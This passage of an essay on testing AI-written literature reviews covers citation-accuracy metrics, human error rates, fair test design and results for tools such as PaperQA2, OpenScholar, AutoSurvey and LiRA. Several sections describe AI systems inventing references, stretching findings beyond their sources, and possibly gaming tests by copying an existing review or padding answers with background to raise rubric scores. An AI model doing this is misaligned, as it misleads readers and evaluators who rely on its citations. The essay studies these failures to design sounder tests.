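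*SANRA* has no established pass mark, although its designers regard 4 points or fewer as a sign of very poor quality. Inventing one for AI would be risky, because a system could score 8 points, more than the average accepted manuscript, with full marks on the first four items and none for its reasoning or data. A marker can also fill in either scale without opening the cited papers, so a test needs other measures to show whether the review found the right papers and described them correctly.

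### Coverage and citation support

Let R be the set of papers that a review ought to cite and C the set that it does cite. Then

coverage = |R ∩ C| / |R|,

which is the number of papers in both sets divided by the number in R. If checkers examine N cited statements and find that the source bears out S of them,

citation support = S / N.

Coverage is hard to measure because testers must decide which papers belong in R. Even the two researchers in the food-systems project, who were on the same team, agreed only modestly on which papers mattered. Testers often take R from the reference list of a published review, but that list is one team's selection, and a good review could differ from it considerably. A better method would be to ask several specialists separately which papers no competent review could omit, and include in R those that most of them name.

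A short list like this would also fit what Boote and Beile want from students. They reject the idea that a review should cover everything on its topic, and suggest that a student facing a very large literature concentrate on the best evidence or a few key conceptual works. If R contained every relevant paper, a system could raise its coverage by citing hundreds of papers it had hardly used.

Every paper also counts equally towards coverage. A review of the school-hours question that missed only paper B would have 80% coverage but would omit the only favourable study with a comparison group. Examiners therefore need to know which papers are missing as well as how many.

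Measured citation support depends heavily on how checkers treat partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited the citations that AI agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions, using a version of Claude Opus as the judge. About 13% of the citations to publications pointed to papers that did not support the claim. Another 28.1% of all the citations that the judge could evaluate only partly supported the claim, and the headline error rate left these out. On a stricter reading of 25 of them, 10 failed, for example because the source concerned the wrong population or was only loosely related. If the same proportion of the rest failed, the overall error rate would rise to about 25%.

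Even high citation support leaves errors in a long review. Suppose a review has 150 citations and each has a 95% chance of being sound. The expected number of failures is 150 × 0.05 = 7.5, and if the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is

0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

At 99% citation support, the expected number of errors falls to 1.5, but the chance of a flawless review is still only about 22%. A system would need about 99.5% support to have an even chance of producing one. Errors probably cluster, for instance when a system misreads one paper and cites it six times. Clustering makes flawless reviews somewhat more common for a given error rate, but doesn't change the average number of errors.

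Some of the most important statements in a review, such as "No team has measured both grades and exam scores in the same pupils", are about the whole literature and have no citation to check. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested a related weakness by giving six AI systems sets of papers and asking about research questions. Independent checkers examined 38 claims that one of the supplied papers nearly matched the question, and rejected 26 of them. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range around this 68% rejection rate runs from 38% to 100%. But a system that made this mistake in a review would tell a student that someone had already done the project when nobody had. An audit should therefore include a sample of claims about what researchers have and haven't studied, and give specialists time to look for counterexamples. AI systems may be able to do part of this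 work, since their own checks caught 21 of the 26 wrong claims, though they also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

### How often people get citations wrong

Requiring zero errors would be unfair, because human authors make many. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned long before chatbots that cited sources might be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes him and estimates that 14.5% of cited statements in such articles are wrong.

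About two-thirds of those errors were major, meaning that the source contradicted the statement, was unrelated to it or didn't support it. One article cited a paper as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and didn't discuss causes. Minor errors include small inaccuracies and overgeneralisations. One author wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, and another reported no link between a form of vitamin A and cancer when the study had looked only at breast cancer.

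*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives the estimate based on the most studies. It combines 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and reports that 16.9% were wrong to some degree and 8.0% seriously wrong, with no improvement since the 1980s. At these rates, a human author's 150 citations would include about 25 errors, 12 of them serious. An AI system whose citations supported its claims 95% of the time would have a lower error rate, if the checkers had applied the same definitions to both.

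That condition matters because estimates of human error also depend on the counting method. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite one reference several times. If an article has 100 references, cites them 166 times and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% by reference but 15% by citation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 figure using an estimated number of citations, it fell to 17.0%.

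Medicine may not be typical. The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports a study of five history journals in which 24.27% of citations did not substantiate the claim. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025), in an applied psychology journal, found a rate of 44.8% in a review of more than 1,400 papers. The gap between 17% and 45% is probably too large to come only from differences in care between fields. Much of it may come from different definitions or selections of papers.

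None of these figures is a good substitute for a student's error rate. Baethge and Jergas note that most of the studies they combined examined original research articles, and few examined reviews. A student might also check sources more carefully than a busy professor, or understand them less well. The only way to find out the students' error rate is to audit their reviews in the same test, with the same checkers. The checkers will need a clear rule, but they can agree reasonably well. In the seven medical studies that measured agreement, the average kappa was 0.73.

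Invented references should be counted separately from misread ones. If a review misreads a real paper, the reader can open the paper and find the mistake. The reader can't do that with an invented reference, which many examiners would also treat as misconduct. One invented reference might reasonably be enough to fail a review that passed on everything else.

### A fair test

The testers should draw the review topics at random from a list that the AI's developer did not choose, such as the titles of newly registered doctoral projects in several fields. A developer who picks the topics can avoid subjects where the important work is in books or behind paywalls.

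Students in the relevant field should write reviews of the same topics as the AI, to the same word limit, in a stated amount of time and with normal access to a university library. They should work without AI, or the test will compare one AI-assisted review with another. Using reviews from old theses would take less work, but the AI may have been trained on them, and their authors had a different set of papers available. If each new review takes a working month of 160 hours, 100 of them would take 16,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work.

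Testers also have to decide what access to give the AI. To test how well it can review a literature, they should give it the same library access as the students. To test what a customer could get from the product, they should give it only what the product comes with. Both tests are reasonable, but a system could pass one and fail the other.

At least three specialists should mark each review without knowing who wrote it, after the testers have put all the reviews into the same format. The specialists should be able to open the cited papers, unlike the judges in the Harvard study of referee reports, who never saw the articles under review. Testers should also ask the specialists to guess which reviews the AI wrote. If they usually guess right, their opinions of AI may have affected their marks.

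For the master's bar, the testers should mix in some student reviews that other examiners have failed. Boote and Beile cite interviews in which experienced Australian examiners of research theses said they usually began reading a thesis expecting it to pass. If the examiners in a test pass nearly everything, an AI's pass is weak evidence that its review meets the bar.

*A pass mark fixed in advance.* A rule chosen after the results are in can be made to fit either side's hopes. It can also be too easy from the start, as in the philosophy market, where an AI idea passed with a judge unless it came last of four. For doctoral parity, the obvious measure is the win rate, the share of decided comparisons that the AI wins, but it is uncertain in a small sample. With n independent comparisons and a true win rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

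1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 decided comparisons and a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way (1.96 × 0.05). An AI that won 55 of 100 comparisons could have a true win rate anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so students could still be slightly better. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires 385 comparisons, and reducing it to 3 points requires nearly 1,100. These totals exclude ties, so if a quarter of pairs are tied, getting 100 decided comparisons requires about 133 pairs.

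The testers could agree beforehand that the AI has reached parity if the whole margin of error around its win rate lies above 40%, since no sample can show that two groups are exactly equal. The AI would need to win about 50 of 100 decided comparisons. An AI slightly worse than the students could still pass, and a stricter rule would need more comparisons.

The comparisons also have to be different pairs of reviews. Suppose ten examiners each judge the same ten pairs. There are 100 verdicts, but the examiners will tend to agree about each pair. With m examiners for each of n pairs and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the results are worth roughly

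nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent comparisons. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 verdicts are worth about 18, and the margin of error is 23 points.

In a citation audit, two checkers should independently compare a random sample of citations from every review, human and AI, with the sources. They should report major errors, minor errors, partial support and invented references separately, so that readers can apply their own standard. Twenty citations from each of 100 AI reviews would give a sample of 2,000. If 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point, or somewhat more because errors cluster within reviews.

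The simplest limit on human help is to allow one prompt and no editing, and to send the first result to the examiners. A person who asks for several drafts and submits the best one contributes a good deal of judgement. If each draft has a 30% chance of passing and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so an expert who could recognise a passing draft would usually have one to submit. This tests the expert and the system together, though it may be a sensible way to use AI. Students get advice from supervisors too, so a test could allow everybody one round of comments, provided the testers published them.

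### Topics that someone has already reviewed

An AI system can do well in a test by finding a published review of the same topic and following it. If that review included the observation that later school hours raised grades but not exam scores, the system could repeat it without comparing the studies itself. Examiners who didn't know the review would give the system credit for synthesis. Its coverage would also look excellent, particularly if the testers had taken their list of relevant studies from the same review.

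Students also read earlier reviews, and should, but they are then supposed to read the original papers and don't always. Baethge and Jergas found that 5.3% of medical quotations were secondary, meaning that the author cited a source such as a review for a finding that came from another paper. An audit can look for the same problem in AI reviews by checking whether their mistakes match those in an earlier review.

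Blocking the earlier review from the system's search tool only partly prevents copying, because other papers may summarise it and the model may have learned its contents in training. Testers can reduce the problem by picking topics with no recent review, or topics where important studies have appeared since both the last review and the end of the model's training data. In the second case, a system that only copies the old review will miss the new studies or mention them without changing the review's conclusion. Both kinds of topic may, however, be newer and narrower than those of most theses.

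### Old models in new papers

A proper test takes a long time because the testers have to commission reviews, wait for students to write them, find examiners, analyse the marks and get a paper through peer review. OpenScholar's article in *Nature* appeared nearly two years after the release of GPT-4o, one of the models it tested. A failure reported in such a paper is weak evidence about the systems on sale when the paper is published, since a newer model may have overcome the problem.

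The strict deadline applies to the date the system that wrote the reviews became available, not the date the paper was published. A 2026 paper that reports a success may have used a model released that year, which would be too late. A 2027 paper could still show that the strict forecast came true if the system it tested was on sale by 31 December 2025.

Testers have to record the exact model, the date they ran it and the tools it had, because developers often update a product without renaming it, and an old model with a new search program may write a better review than it did originally. It is safest to generate and store the reviews before the deadline, even if the money for examiners comes later, because the developer may withdraw the model before the examiners can be paid.

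## Tests of early retrieval agents, 2022 to 2024

Better systems have since replaced the retrieval agents that researchers tested between 2022 and 2024, but much of the early optimism about AI-written reviews rested on three of them: Elicit, PaperQA2 and OpenScholar. All three came out well before the strict deadline, so their successes count towards the forecast, but their failures are much weaker evidence against it.

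### From a question to a cited answer

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues built PaperQA2 at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, and describe it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). PaperQA2 and OpenScholar follow roughly the same steps. Both teams ran their systems with individual steps removed or altered, which helps to show where each step goes wrong.

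Academic search engines tend to work better with keywords than with whole questions, so PaperQA2's language model starts by writing a keyword search. OpenScholar compares the question with the passages in its own collection, sends keywords to the search engine Semantic Scholar, and runs the question through a web search restricted to academic sites. It takes Semantic Scholar's ten most-cited papers for each set of keywords, which favours older and better-known work.

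This step fails when the keywords differ from the terms used in the papers, as with "bell times" in the school example. An agent can recover by looking at what it has found and searching again. The original PaperQA could already do this, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. When Skarlinski and colleagues made PaperQA2 follow a fixed sequence instead (search, gather evidence, answer), its accuracy fell significantly. But even in its most accurate runs, the agent averaged 1.26 searches per question, so it usually searched only once.

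*Retrieving and ranking passages.* The software cuts each paper into passages, which in OpenScholar are 250 words long. A small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then does the same with the question. PaperQA2 measures how close a question's vector q is to a passage's vector p by

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

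which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. This is fast, because the program can compute the passages' vectors in advance, but it is also crude, because the model has to encode each passage without knowing what the question will be. OpenScholar therefore passes its candidates to a second model, a reranker, which looks at the question and the passage together. Without the reranker, the version of OpenScholar that used GPT-4o dropped from 39.5 to 22.9 on a citation score with a maximum of 100.

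Ranking by passage can also separate a finding from its weaknesses. Paper E reports the fall in exam scores in one part and the change to a harder exam in another. The first passage closely matches a question about school hours and results, but the second may hardly mention school hours. An agent could retrieve only the first and report a misleading result, even though the paper explains the problem.

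PaperQA2's language model goes through the 30 best-matching passages one at a time, summarising whatever bears on the question and scoring each passage's relevance out of ten. This shrinks a passage of about 2,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) to between 200 and 400, so the final answer can draw on many more passages. Removing this step made PaperQA2 significantly less accurate, but using a weak model for the summaries, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3, made it less accurate still. The model that writes the final answer receives the summaries instead of the passages, so it can't check them against the originals for mistakes.

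PaperQA2 can also follow citations. It starts from papers with a passage that scored at least eight, then looks up the works they cite and the later works that cite them. Researchers do this too, and it is a good way to find papers that use unfamiliar keywords. For example, a paper on "bell times" would probably cite others on "start times".

To write the answer, the model receives the best evidence and an instruction to cite a source for each part. PaperQA2 normally uses 15 summaries and OpenScholar ten passages. Asai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did better with ten passages than with five but got worse with more than ten, although it could accept far longer texts. After further training on scientific material, the same model could handle 20. Even 20 passages is a small amount of evidence for a thesis review, which may cite 150 papers.

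OpenScholar's model writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as that a type of evidence is missing, then searches again if necessary and revises. In training data that Asai and colleagues generated, a model judge rated the first draft higher than the final one about 20% of the time, because the revisions had introduced repetition or needless changes. Finally, the model looks for claims without adequate citations and adds sources from the passages it retrieved. It does not delete claims that remain unsupported. A supervisor would discourage a student from writing a sentence first and finding a reference afterwards, because the student may settle for a paper that only roughly fits.

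### Elicit in 2022

The first version of Elicit used a simpler form of this process. Ought chose literature reviews as Elicit's first task partly because researchers most wanted help with them. Byun and Stuhlmüller, in their essay for the OECD, give the example of a user who asks about the effect of creatine, a food supplement, on cognition. Elicit returned relevant papers with an answer drawn from each abstract, and the user could then ask for more details of the studies.

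GPT-3 sometimes made things up even when answering a question in one sentence from a single abstract, where it could have copied out the most relevant sentence. Ought then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the task. Its answers became clearer and more relevant, but at first it invented more. Better training examples cut misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable. Ought (2022) advised users to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate.

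At an error rate of 10%, a table of 20 papers would contain two misrepresentations on average. If the errors were independent, about 12% of such tables (0.9²⁰) would contain none. A user would have to check every row, although that might still be quicker than finding and summarising the papers without the tool. One researcher used Elicit to search, summarise and rephrase material for a review intended for publication, but assembled the review without it.

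In September 2022 Elicit added a feature that combined the top results into a direct answer, which brought it closer to synthesis. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried it and warned readers not to assume that the four sources it cited were the best available or that Elicit had interpreted them correctly. An answer limited to four sources could not cite all five of the school-hours papers, even if the system found them all.

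Two years later Skarlinski and colleagues tried Elicit on a much harder test, which they had devised for PaperQA2. Elicit was the only retrieval system they tested that failed to beat language models without retrieval. They could use only its answers to the first 147 questions, because its makers then changed its algorithm, after which it declined to answer more than 90% of the rest. The test is not a very fair measure of Elicit, which Ought had designed to give an overview of many papers rather than to find one obscure fact.

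### PaperQA2 and the search for obscure facts

That test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. Each is about a finding that appears in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature, so someone who has read only abstracts should fail. Each question includes "insufficient information" as an answer choice.

For comparison, nine people who had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one, answered sets of the same questions. They had about a week for each set, could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and agreed not to use AI. Skarlinski and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share answered correctly among those where the person or system gave an answer. PaperQA2 had an accuracy of 66.0% and a precision of 85.2%, and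 the people 67.7% and 73.8%. In round numbers, this is what would happen with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Biologists | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 and the biologists gave almost the same number of correct answers, but PaperQA2 gave half as many wrong ones. This is valuable in a literature review because a gap does less harm than a false statement. Skarlinski and colleagues call PaperQA2's precision superhuman.

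The biologists had more reason to guess than PaperQA2, though. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so a biologist who had narrowed the options to two would do best to pick one. PaperQA2 was instructed to say that it couldn't answer if the evidence was insufficient. The biologists might have been more precise if wrong answers had reduced their pay.

The team added 101 of the questions after doing most of the engineering, to check whether they had tuned PaperQA2 too closely to the first 147. Accuracy hardly changed, which reassured them. Precision, where PaperQA2 had the advantage, looks less stable. It was 9 to 11 points lower on the new questions with each of the three language models compared, falling from 91.3% to 81.8% with GPT-4 Turbo. That is still higher than the biologists' overall figure, and the uncertainty on the smaller set is large, but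 PaperQA2's lead over people on new questions may be narrower than the headline result.

LitQA2 also showed how quickly publishing a test can make its scores unreliable. In a later round, several people scored above 90% on questions where others had averaged 66%. The questions had been on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and other websites had copied them, so a Google search returned the answers. The team threw out those results. PaperQA2 was unaffected because it had no access to Google, but a newer agent that searches the open web could have the same unfair advantage.

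### Articles about genes

FutureHouse also used PaperQA2 to write longer texts. Its program WikiCrow made four requests to PaperQA2 for each human gene, covering structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then had GPT-4 Turbo write an overview and joined the pieces. Each article took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50. According to Pearson's November 2024 *Nature* feature, *Can AI Review the Scientific Literature*, the team later produced entries for some 17,000 genes, most of which had no detailed page before.

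Skarlinski and colleagues compared articles on 240 genes with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes, leaving out Wikipedia's unfinished pages. Four experts graded 375 statements without knowing where each came from. After removing statements that they couldn't sensibly grade, these were the results:

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,219 words | 890 words |
| Cited, and the source supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
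| Cited, but the source doesn't support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Sources supported 86.1% of WikiCrow's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. The team sorted the unsupported statements by hand and found fewer reasoning errors, such as overstating a finding, in WikiCrow (12) than in Wikipedia (26). The gap was smaller for statements that were probably true but cited the wrong source or one that was too broad (10 in WikiCrow, 16 in Wikipedia).

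Human error rates in published articles are a better comparison for postgraduate work than Wikipedia, which volunteers write over many years and no examiner assesses. In WikiCrow's articles, 13.9% of cited statements lacked support, slightly below the 16.9% of quotations that Baethge and Jergas found to be wrong in medical papers. The counting rules differ, so these figures aren't good evidence that WikiCrow cited more accurately than medical researchers, but they suggest that by September 2024 a retrieval agent could cite about as reliably as published authors in a narrow, factual field. At WikiCrow's error rate, a review with 150 citations would still have about 21 unsupported statements.

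The graders also saw only individual statements, so they could not tell whether an article had left out an important study, repeated itself or put trivial facts first. PaperQA2 did not have to plan the articles' structure, because its developers had chosen the same headings for every gene.

### Looking for contradictions

Skarlinski and colleagues came closer to testing synthesis with ContraCrow, a program that took claims from 93 biology papers and used PaperQA2 to search the literature for conflicting findings. One paper reported that patients with colorectal cancer lived longer when they had more of a certain protein, and a study published the following year found the opposite. ContraCrow flagged an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper.

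Experts who read ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited agreed with 70 of 100 such verdicts. In case the reasoning had swayed them, the team gave five experts 30 claims and the relevant passages without ContraCrow's verdict. These experts agreed with one another 75.5% of the time but with ContraCrow only 60.4%, which is not much better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident and too readily treated differences between studies as contradictions.

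A literature review has to explain conflicts between papers as well as identify them. ContraCrow might have detected that papers A and B on school hours disagreed with C and D, but its output could not include the more useful observation that A and B measured grades while C and D measured exam scores.

The agent correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of 42 invented claims that, as far as the team could establish, nobody had ever studied. Students need this ability when they identify a gap in the literature, but they also need to recognize when a claim has been studied, because the serious mistake is to announce a gap that somebody has already filled. The test didn't measure this second ability, so a program that always reported a lack of evidence would have scored 100%.

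### OpenScholar against an hour of expert work

The most relevant early test compared OpenScholar directly with researchers' writing. Its developers' benchmark, ScholarQABench, has nearly 3,000 questions written by experts in computer science, biomedicine, neuroscience and physics. For 108 of them, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers with citations, using search engines but no AI, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each.

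Sixteen experts then compared these answers with AI answers to the same questions. Twelve of the sixteen had also written answers, but nobody judged a question of their own. Asai and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a search tool, OpenScholar with a small model they had trained themselves, and OpenScholar with GPT-4o. They also scored citations automatically, checking the share of statements that had adequate citations (recall, R) and the share of citations that were relevant and necessary (precision, P), and combining the two as

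F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the table, the last column leaves out ties.

| System | Citation F1 (out of 100) | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 0.7 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 42.8 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 37.5 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

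The published version of the study gives the same preference figures, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026).

If each question counts as one comparison, the margin of error is about 48% to 68% for the small model's win rate and about 67% to 83% for the larger model's. Both models would pass a parity rule that required the whole margin to lie above 40%. So in 2024 an AI system could already match or beat doctoral students and postdocs at writing short answers that a person could write in an hour.

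Length explains little of the experts' preference for OpenScholar's answers. These were at least twice as long as the human answers, and judges often prefer longer texts, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the answers to 50 questions to about 333 words each, close to the human average. Experts rated the short version as good as or better than the human answer 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full version. Fluent writing doesn't explain the preference either, since GPT-4o on its own scored highest for organisation but still lost to the human answers, apparently because it covered too little.

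Accuracy is a bigger worry. The judges spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, hardly longer than it takes to read the two answers, so they can't have checked many of the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to the overall quality of the writing than to its accuracy. The table also suggests that experts' preferences don't always match citation accuracy, since the version they liked best had a lower citation score than the small model. The automatic score is probably too harsh on every system, because it counts a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in the sentence next to it. But if experts only have to choose the answer they prefer, without opening the sources, the test could fail to detect bad citations.

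The experts commented that OpenScholar's citations were sometimes out of date or less relevant than the representative work in the field. Akari Asai, the study's lead author, says that an early prototype that used Google's search results was worse, and might cite only one paper or take material from a blog post.

Another part of ScholarQABench uses rubrics instead of judges. For 100 questions in computer science, two experts listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a language model checked each answer against the list. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 57.7 out of 100, GPT-4o alone 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage, because Asai and colleagues had to run their own copy without the paywalled papers that FutureHouse could use. The rubrics also tended to include background that the question didn't strictly require. Language models are good at supplying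 background, so a system could raise its score by adding it without answering the question any better.

### How far a short answer is from a review

These are good results for finding facts and writing a few hundred words about them. The systems could do much of the first two tasks in a literature review, finding the work and interpreting each paper. In late 2024 it was reasonable to expect rapid progress on the remaining tasks, particularly since the systems were cheap and the underlying models were improving.

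But the tests left out much of what makes a review difficult. LitQA2 supplied the questions, whereas a student writing a thesis has to decide which questions the review should answer and which of several hundred papers deserve a paragraph. Nobody in these studies checked whether an 8,000-word text was coherent or whether its conclusion followed from the papers it described.

Someone could try to build a review by asking OpenScholar 20 questions and joining the answers, as WikiCrow did with its four sections. Each answer might be better than what a postdoc could write in an hour. But the system would write each answer without access to the others, so they would probably repeat some of the same papers and could contradict one another. In the school example, one answer might deal with teachers' grades and another with exam scores, and no answer would compare them. Developers who later built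 systems to write whole surveys had to find ways to plan and revise the text as a whole.

The tests were also easier because both benchmarks cover the sciences, where much of the literature is free to read and many questions have factual answers. ScholarQABench has no questions from the social sciences, and a history thesis would be harder still because it relies on older books and involves arguments over interpretation. The teams that built PaperQA2 and OpenScholar also designed the main tests of them, and FutureHouse used LitQA2 to guide PaperQA2's development.

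In a feature for *Nature*, Pearson reported that AI search tools could help people write narrative reviews but could not yet produce a high-quality one by themselves.

### What replaced them

Elicit's makers now offer research reports and systematic reviews as well as tables of papers. They still warn users on their help pages, in nearly the same terms as in 2022, that Elicit can miss the nuance of a paper or misunderstand what a source refers to.

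PaperQA2 ran mainly on a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Google and then OpenAI released deep-research agents within months of the study.

Ai2, the institute behind OpenScholar, turned it into ScholarQA, which became the report-writing part of the product Asta. Ai2 then built DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports. Other developers built *Medea*, an agent for discovering new medical treatments, with a component named after OpenScholar that writes up the papers it has screened. Ai2 also developed the computer-science questions in ScholarQABench into ScholarQA-CS2, which replaced them and is now part of a larger benchmark, AstaBench.

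## Automatic benchmarks of whole reviews

Since 2024, developers have also built systems that write complete reviews. They grade these reviews mainly with software, because an AI-written survey (the usual name for a review article in computer science) can be as long as a short book, and few experts would read hundreds of them.

### From an outline to a survey

In *AutoSurvey* (2024), Wang, Guo and colleagues set out a method whose main steps later systems have largely kept. They had to work around two limits of models at the time. Hundreds of papers would not fit into a single prompt, and even models that accepted more than 100,000 tokens of input could write only a few thousand at once.

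To outline a review, AutoSurvey retrieves 1,200 papers from a collection of 530,000 in computer science and randomly divides their abstracts into batches. A language model writes an outline for each batch, then merges these into one outline with eight sections and a short description of each subsection.

The software uses each subsection's description to find 60 papers, and the model writes the subsection from the first 1,500 tokens of each paper. It drafts the subsections in parallel, which is fast but means that the model can't take account of one draft when writing another.

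The model revises each subsection alongside its neighbours, removing repetition and correcting citations that don't match the cited papers. The program does all this twice and keeps the survey that gets the higher score from the models it uses as judges.

This method could still miss the problem with paper E in the school-hours example, because the first 1,500 tokens of a paper often end before the methods section. Revising neighbouring subsections together also doesn't resolve a contradiction between sections two and seven.

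Wang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Each survey took about three minutes and cost $1.20. They compared surveys on 20 topics with published human ones, using three language models as judges. At 64,000 tokens, AutoSurvey averaged 4.62 out of 5 for content, and the human surveys averaged 4.88. Sources supported 82% of the claims in AutoSurvey's surveys and 86% of those in the human surveys. At 8,000 tokens, AutoSurvey scored slightly higher than the humans for content, 4.61 to 4.52.

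These scores are weak evidence that a small model had almost matched published surveys by mid-2024, because the content score barely changes when the citations get much worse. When Wang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey without retrieval, so that the model wrote from memory, citation precision (the share of citations that are relevant) fell from 77% to 52%, but the content score fell only from 4.57 to 4.44. An examiner who learned that nearly half the citations were irrelevant would lower the mark by much more.

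The team also examined 100 unsupported claims by hand. In 51 of them the model had stretched a finding beyond what the source showed, in 39 it had cited an irrelevant paper, and in 10 it had misrepresented the source. Stretched findings are probably the hardest for a reader to spot, because the cited paper is on the right subject and the claim sounds reasonable.

### LiRA's four agents

*LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the same approach. Its four agents have different instructions but all run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. An outline drafter plans about eight sections from up to 50 of the references. A writer drafts each subsection in about 1,000 words, using the references that best match the subsection's description. An editor improves the style and transitions without changing the facts. A reviewer checks the outline and drafts against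 criteria adapted from guidelines for systematic reviews, and can send work back up to three times.

To reduce invented references, the agents cite each paper by its full title, which ties the claim to a particular paper more firmly than a number does. Software later converts the titles to numbers.

Go and colleagues, several of whom work for the publisher Elsevier, tested LiRA on the topics of 250 published reviews. Half were in computer science, and the others covered 23 subject areas, including business and microbiology. Every system used GPT-4o mini and received the human review's reference list, so the main test did not measure how well the systems could find relevant papers.

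| | One long prompt | AutoSurvey | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, computer science (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.78 | 4.13 |
| Writing, 23 subject areas (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Citations, computer science (0–1) | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Citations, 23 subject areas (0–1) | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

LiRA's lead in writing came mostly from structure. Its lead in citations over the single prompt looks enormous, but the score penalises short reviews. Go and colleagues multiply citation recall, the share of claims that the references support, by

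1 − e^(−0.01n),

where n is the average number of claims in a system's reviews. If every claim were properly supported, a system averaging 20 claims would still score only 18% for recall, while one averaging 300 would score 95%. The single prompt may therefore have scored badly partly because it produced short reviews.

Imitating human working habits in more detail didn't help. Most scores fell slightly when the team added a researcher agent that analysed every abstract before writing began. The editor also lowered several scores.

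In a more realistic test, LiRA received papers from a search program instead of the human author's list. Only two of seven measures got significantly worse, and the coverage score fell from 3.89 to 3.84. Go and colleagues conclude that LiRA can work nearly as well in real use. Another explanation is that the measures hardly respond to which papers a review uses. In the food-systems study by Lahlou and colleagues, a different set of papers changed the whole slant of the review.

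Three experts also compared extracts from LiRA's reviews and human-written ones on 30 topics, and favoured LiRA's. They saw a title, an outline and a passage from each review, so they could judge its plan and style but not whether the full text was coherent.

### Deep-research agents on 100 tasks

AutoSurvey and LiRA follow steps their developers fixed in advance, whereas deep-research agents choose their next search based on what they have already read. Short factual questions are an easy way to measure this ability, but *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out that long reports have no reference answers. Graders of long reports therefore need another standard.

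Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use another report as the standard. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts wrote the tasks, with the number in each field based on what people had asked a search chatbot, so many are not academic literature reviews. A model judge draws up criteria for each task and weights them. It then scores the agent's report (S_a) and a reference report (S_r), and the agent's final score is

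100 × S_a / (S_a + S_r).

A score of 50 means the judge gave the two reports equal marks, and a score of 47 means the agent's report received about 89% of the reference report's marks. A second program checks whether each cited web page supports the statement it is cited for.

| System | Report score | Citations that support the statement | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94% | 10 |
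| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.1 | 82% | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 94% | 32 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90% | 31 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81% | 111 |

The same Gemini model scored almost 14 points more as a deep-research agent than with an ordinary search tool, and gave more than three times as many supported citations. But the agent also gave more unsupported citations, about 25 per report if the averages in the table are combined, compared with about two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's citation error rate, 19%, is close to the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas found in medical articles, although the counting rules differ.

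These scores can't show whether the agents write as well as people, because the reference reports came from Gemini's deep-research agent in April 2025. A score of 50 would mean that an agent did as well as that agent. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the top-scoring agent were also from the Gemini family.

### Writing the related-work section of a paper

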